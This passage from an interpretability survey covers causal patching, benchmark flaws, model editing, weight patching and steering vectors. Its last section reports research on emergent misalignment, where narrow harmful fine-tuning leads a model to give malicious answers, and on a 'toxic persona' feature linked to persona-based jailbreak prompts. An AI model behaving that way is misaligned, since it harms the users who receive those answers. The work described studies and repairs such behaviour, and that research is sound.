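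Inside the network, training to match the total effect T no longer prevents the problem, because a single site normally produces only part of T. Training to match T with squared error gave effects a median of 0.09 T above G, almost as far above as with cross-entropy (0.11 T). CDAS has a similar weakness because its objective is to reproduce the other prompt's complete prediction from one site. CDAS had a clear effect beyond G\* at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where G\* wasn't significantly above zero, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues addresses a different problem, since it penalises unnatural activations rather than large effects.

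When the squared error used the site's own G as its target, the learned direction's effect ended up close to G. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the direction is the right one, because G was the training target. Comparing directions computed without training is more convincing. Outside the indirect object tasks, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect, as expected from the theory.

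The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the final state. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The comparison between DAS and whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects are measured exactly. But these maps cover in detail only models with up to a billion parameters, and G\* misses effects that require three or more parts of the sentence together.

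### What benchmark scores measure

CausalGym ranks methods by how far their patches shift the log-odds. At each of the nine published model sizes, the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other methods did so in only 112 of 1,740.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the two sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Across five Pythia models, correcting the error raised the median score of the difference of means on those tasks from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98. Probes reached 0.96–1.00, while DAS remained at 1.9–3.7. The published scores therefore understate the simpler methods' performance. Arora and colleagues had already suspected that much of DAS's lead came from its access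 to the output. Their scores corrected for arbitrary answers are consistent with this, since DAS then beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models.

The sentiment direction's score is weaker evidence of an excess over 100% than it appears. Rerunning the original code on Pythia-1.4B with three random starts gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Of seven models, only Pythia-410M came close to a clear excess, at 198.8%, but its interval also included 100% after accounting for the small number of test prompts. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but tested it at every position, so training did not optimize the direction for the all-position patch that produced the score.

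Other benchmarks count how often the patched model gives the expected answer. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, it can raise this count as long as whole-state patching still gets some prompts wrong. Once both methods get every prompt right, their counts are equal even if the direction's effect is larger. Two directions with the same accuracy may therefore differ in how much of their effect the network itself produces.

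RAVEL, one of these benchmarks, also tests whether a patch changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing others, such as its language. Whole-state patching is bound to fail this test because it replaces all the attributes at once. We can use it as a reference for the size of a method's effect, but not for how well the method separates one concept from another.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that its method, MFA, scores 3 to 16 points higher than principal components and sparse autoencoders on RAVEL. For both MFA and sparse autoencoders, a trained mask selects the components that best match the benchmark's variable, so the two are compared on similar terms. But the ranking alone doesn't show how much of MFA's effect the network would produce without this selection.

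### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate an activation and swap some of the rotated coordinates. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding parts of the network. The theory allows any map between the variables and those parts, not just rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a flexible, invertible neural network as this alignment map, φ. They applied φ to the two activations, h and h′, swapped some coordinates, and converted the result back with the inverse of φ.

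They prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

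The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If each input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and move the activation to a value that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In practice, training found such maps even where the fifth assumption failed. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object sentences and an algorithm whose one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task, patching with a non-linear map gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. Pythia-410M begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout the model's training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with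 the model's.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map will miss concepts the model encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they can't formally justify the preference. They also note that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests these maps too can learn part of the task.

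One reply is that a map should count only if it works on new data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an old debate in philosophy. Early accounts of computation required only that some mapping exist from a system's physical states to a program's states, and critics objected that this makes it trivial to implement a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

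Testing on held-out prompts is a good way to detect a map that memorises names. It is a weaker test for an excess, where patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, because the single directions in the experiments above produced an excess on held-out prompts too. Requiring the map to be linear doesn't rule out an excess either, since patching one direction is enough to produce it.

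In the part of the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task that asked for causal variables, one team submitted two extensions of DAS, one of them non-linear. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a non-linear map can find features that aren't in the model. Patching the whole state provides a useful reference, although the effects of non-linear parts needn't add up to the effect of the whole. In a randomly initialised model, replacing an entire layer only reproduces the model's untrained answer to the other prompt, so a learned map with perfect accuracy on that model would look suspicious.

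### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following check whenever a researcher reports the effect e of a learned direction:

1. **Measure G\*** at the site of the learned patch, and give a confidence interval. If the site is a whole layer or the final state, G\* is simply T.
2. **Report the ratio e/G\*.** If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
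3. **Look for effects without a reference.** If e is clearly above zero but G\* is not, don't take e as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with the later attention weights fixed, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the context.

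The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three rows come from the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The last row comes from a prompt ending in "I felt very". All effects are given as multiples of T.

| Site | Learned direction (e) | Whole state (G\*) | Learned direction with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
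| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the direction captures part of what the network passes on. G\* may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another word, so a ratio below 1 doesn't count against the direction. At "cherished", the direction has 8.5 times the effect of the whole state, and nearly all of the excess disappears when attention is fixed. At the final state, no attention follows the patch, so the excess comes entirely from the angle between the gradient and the change. At "very", patching the direction changes the answer, although patching the whole state has no clear effect.

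A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the check measures only the size of an effect. Makelov and colleagues found a residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small that they judged highly faithful to the model's computation, yet Tanyel and Ayvaz note that patching it had 1.14 times the effect of patching the whole stream.

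## Using edits and steering to test a located component

If patching suggests that a model recalls a fact in certain layers, those layers should also be a good place to change the fact. Researchers often test a located component by editing its weights or adding a vector to its activations. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as support for the location. But the same intervention might work just as well elsewhere in the model.

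### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared two numbers at nine of the model's 28 layers. The first was the tracing effect, the share of the right answer's lost probability that returned when they restored a window of five MLP layers. The second was the success of an edit meant to replace the right answer with a false one. An edit that raises the false answer's probability from p to p′ scores (p′ − p)/(1 − p), so a complete success scores 1.

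For the main experiment they used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues had introduced with causal tracing. ROME makes a rank-one edit to an MLP layer's output matrix, changing it from W to W + baᵀ. If h is the vector of neuron activations in that layer, the edit adds (a·h)b to the layer's output. ROME chooses a so that the edit responds to the subject of the fact, and b so that the model gives the new answer.

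At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all facts and layers, the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result doesn't depend on ROME's high scores. When Hase and colleagues tested the edits on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 28% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

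They then tried several kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, to find one whose success tracing would predict. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that adds noise to the subject's name, as causal tracing does, and edits the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. There it added up to 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

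These experiments used two localisation methods, noise and zero ablation, and both have known problems. Token replacement might predict how well edits work more accurately, but it would have to be much more accurate to be useful for choosing a layer.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but that only some do. Information about the subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer may override what the others contribute.

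Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on the dormant pathways that patching along a direction can activate. Suppose that patching an MLP's neurons along a direction v changes their activation from h to h + cv. The layer's output then changes by cWv, where W is the MLP's output weight matrix. Adding the rank-one matrix baᵀ to W, with b = Wv and a = ch/‖h‖², changes the output by the same vector, because a·h = c. An edit to the weights can therefore produce any answer that a one-dimensional patch can produce on this prompt. If the patch works through a dormant pathway, so does the edit, and the layer needn't have stored the fact beforehand.

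This equivalence doesn't tell us how many of the successful edits in GPT-J worked that way, and the two explanations are compatible.

Neither explanation makes the tracing results wrong. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing tests where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, and editing tests where a change to the weights best alters the answer. They note that tracing helped show the importance of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average when it edits the representation at that token. But if the questions are different, a successful edit doesn't confirm a location that tracing found.

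### Editing random heads

A stricter test compares the located components with random ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They followed an earlier method that trains a probe on each head, selects the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true from false answers, and adds a difference of means to those heads' outputs. They scored the model's answers by multiplying ratings for truthfulness and informativeness.

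With this simple edit, the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect. A researcher could reasonably have stopped there and concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The edit still only added a vector to the outputs of the chosen heads, but training determined the vector and its strength. The edit worked about as well at the selected heads as training the output weights of all the heads, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had a high probe accuracy.

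A trained edit brings in information from its training data, so it may work on any head with a route to the output. The simple edit avoids this problem, but it favours the selected heads because its direction comes from the same activations as the probe. A head with a poor probe therefore also gets a noisy direction, and the difference between selected and random heads may reflect the quality of the edit.

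The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a small, highly effective edit must be where the model represents the concept. Researchers who use edits as evidence should also train equally good edits at random locations and report those results.

### Patching weights instead of activations

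Activation patching can also identify a component that only passes on a signal. Suppose fine-tuning changes component A's weights so that it detects an instruction, and component B copies A's output to a place where later layers read it. If we copy B's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original one, later layers receive the signal, even though B's weights are the same in both models.

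Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying parameters instead of activations. Their method needs two models with the same architecture, such as a base model and a version trained to follow instructions:

1. Give both models the same prompt.
2. Copy the parameters of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model.
3. Run the altered base model and measure how much of the difference between the two models disappears.

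In the example above, copying A's weights restores the signal and copying B's weights does nothing.

Following an instruction affects a whole response, so a logit difference for one token would be a poor measure. Sun and colleagues instead computed a difference of means between prompts with and without the instruction, and measured how similar the residual stream was to this direction at one layer and position. If F is that similarity, a component's score is

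(F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base).

Sun and colleagues tested six instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or avoiding commas, mostly in Llama-3.2-3B. For the capital letters task, activation patching between the two models mainly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests. They interpret the neurons as the source of the signal and the heads as components that collect it and pass it on.

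Here the location did help to predict the effect of an intervention. Copying the top 5% of components into the base model consistently recovered more of the ability to follow instructions when the components were chosen by weight patching than when they were chosen by activation patching. This result is less surprising because the test used the same operation as the weight patching search. Similarly, in the artificial editing task above, tracing predicted edits best when the edit resembled tracing.

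Weight patching locates what changed between two models, so it can't find parts of the ability that the base model already had. Because it changes one component at a time in the base model, as denoising does, it can also miss components that only work together. Sun and colleagues found signs of this among the early neurons, where removing a small group could cause an abrupt collapse although no single neuron was responsible. The scores also depend on the direction used to measure success. Sun and colleagues chose these six tasks because steering along the direction worked reliably on them, but not on the other tasks in the benchmark.

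Patching each neuron's weights exactly took about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate like the one in attribution patching took six seconds, and 80% of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact method's top 1,000. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the overlap was only 49%.

### How reliably steering works

Steering adds αu to the activations, where u is a direction and α sets the strength. If this changes the behaviour as intended, later layers can respond to u. The unmodified model may still make little use of u, as in the speech models that did not use intonation until researchers strengthened the direction that represents it.

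Some steering methods, such as function vectors, directly test whether the components found by patching are enough to produce a behaviour. To build a function vector, the researcher shows a model several examples of a task, such as pairs of a country and its capital, and records each head's average output. She then patches these averages into prompts with uninformative examples to see which heads restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs, and adding it to a prompt with no examples should make the model perform the task. The task vector method instead replaces the residual stream at one layer with the one from a prompt that contains examples, so it doesn't involve choosing heads.

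In the original work on function vectors, about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many model-task combinations exceeded a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples. Each result uses the best layer for that combination.

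| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The best settings came from a search over vector strength and the number of heads. The large gap between the first two columns means that one failed steering attempt is weak evidence against a direction, because another strength might have worked. Even after the search, a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy.

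Claims about location also depend on how many heads are needed. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English into another language also generally needed more heads than translating into English. A small set of heads that works in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

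### Comparing steering vectors with autoencoder features

If a steering vector works because it represents a concept, it should resemble other representations of that concept in the same model. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using four steering methods at five layers. He broke each vector down into features from a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

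Vectors computed without gradient training overlapped with some features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. The gradient-trained vectors changed the model's behaviour the most and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. This would be expected if training on the output selects whichever direction has the largest effect, as it does in DAS.

However, the comparison may be unreliable because the autoencoder may miss a concept or split it among several features, and a feature's label may be wrong. Sparse autoencoders also learn to rebuild whole activations from positive amounts of each feature, so they may break down a steering vector poorly, as it is often a difference between two activations.

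Every method failed at every layer, so the autoencoder may be partly the cause. A useful control would test whether the same procedure can recover a direction that other experiments have shown the model to use. Without this control, the results are a good reason not to infer a vector's meaning from its effect, but they don't show that the vectors lack the concepts.

### A stronger case in GPT-4o

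Steering results are more convincing when they match changes that occur in the model without steering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

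They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and then searched for the features responsible:

1. They ran the model before and after the harmful training on 44 test questions, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
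3. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers became less common.

All ten features passed both steering tests. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

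The feature's activity also tracked the behaviour without steering. Its increase after training perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. The activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still gave no malicious answers on the test. A direction that the model never uses would be unlikely to show this pattern.

The evidence doesn't show that emergent misalignment comes from a single direction. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the retrained models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also chose the ten features by their effect on the same kind of answers they wanted to explain, so the selection favours large effects.

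Later work has adopted the two-way test. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes changes in activity as only correlational and keeps features that can both induce misalignment in the base model and repair it in the misaligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same test to open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Passing in both directions still doesn't prove that a feature caused the original change. Suppose misalignment equals a + b, where a and b are the activities of two features. Both are 0 in the original model, and harmful training raises a to 1 but leaves b unchanged. Adding 1 to b still induces misalignment in the original model, and subtracting 1 from b removes it from the retrained one. The first step guards against this by selecting only features whose activity rose. But a feature whose activity rose slightly could still pass if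 the researcher subtracts much more than the rise.

Patching along the direction avoids this problem. The researcher runs both models on the same text and sets the retrained model's projection on the direction to its value in the original model. In the example, this leaves b at 0 and the misalignment at 1, which correctly shows that b was not responsible. If misalignment falls instead, the size of the fall shows how much of it depended on the change in that projection. She can compare this fall with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same site.
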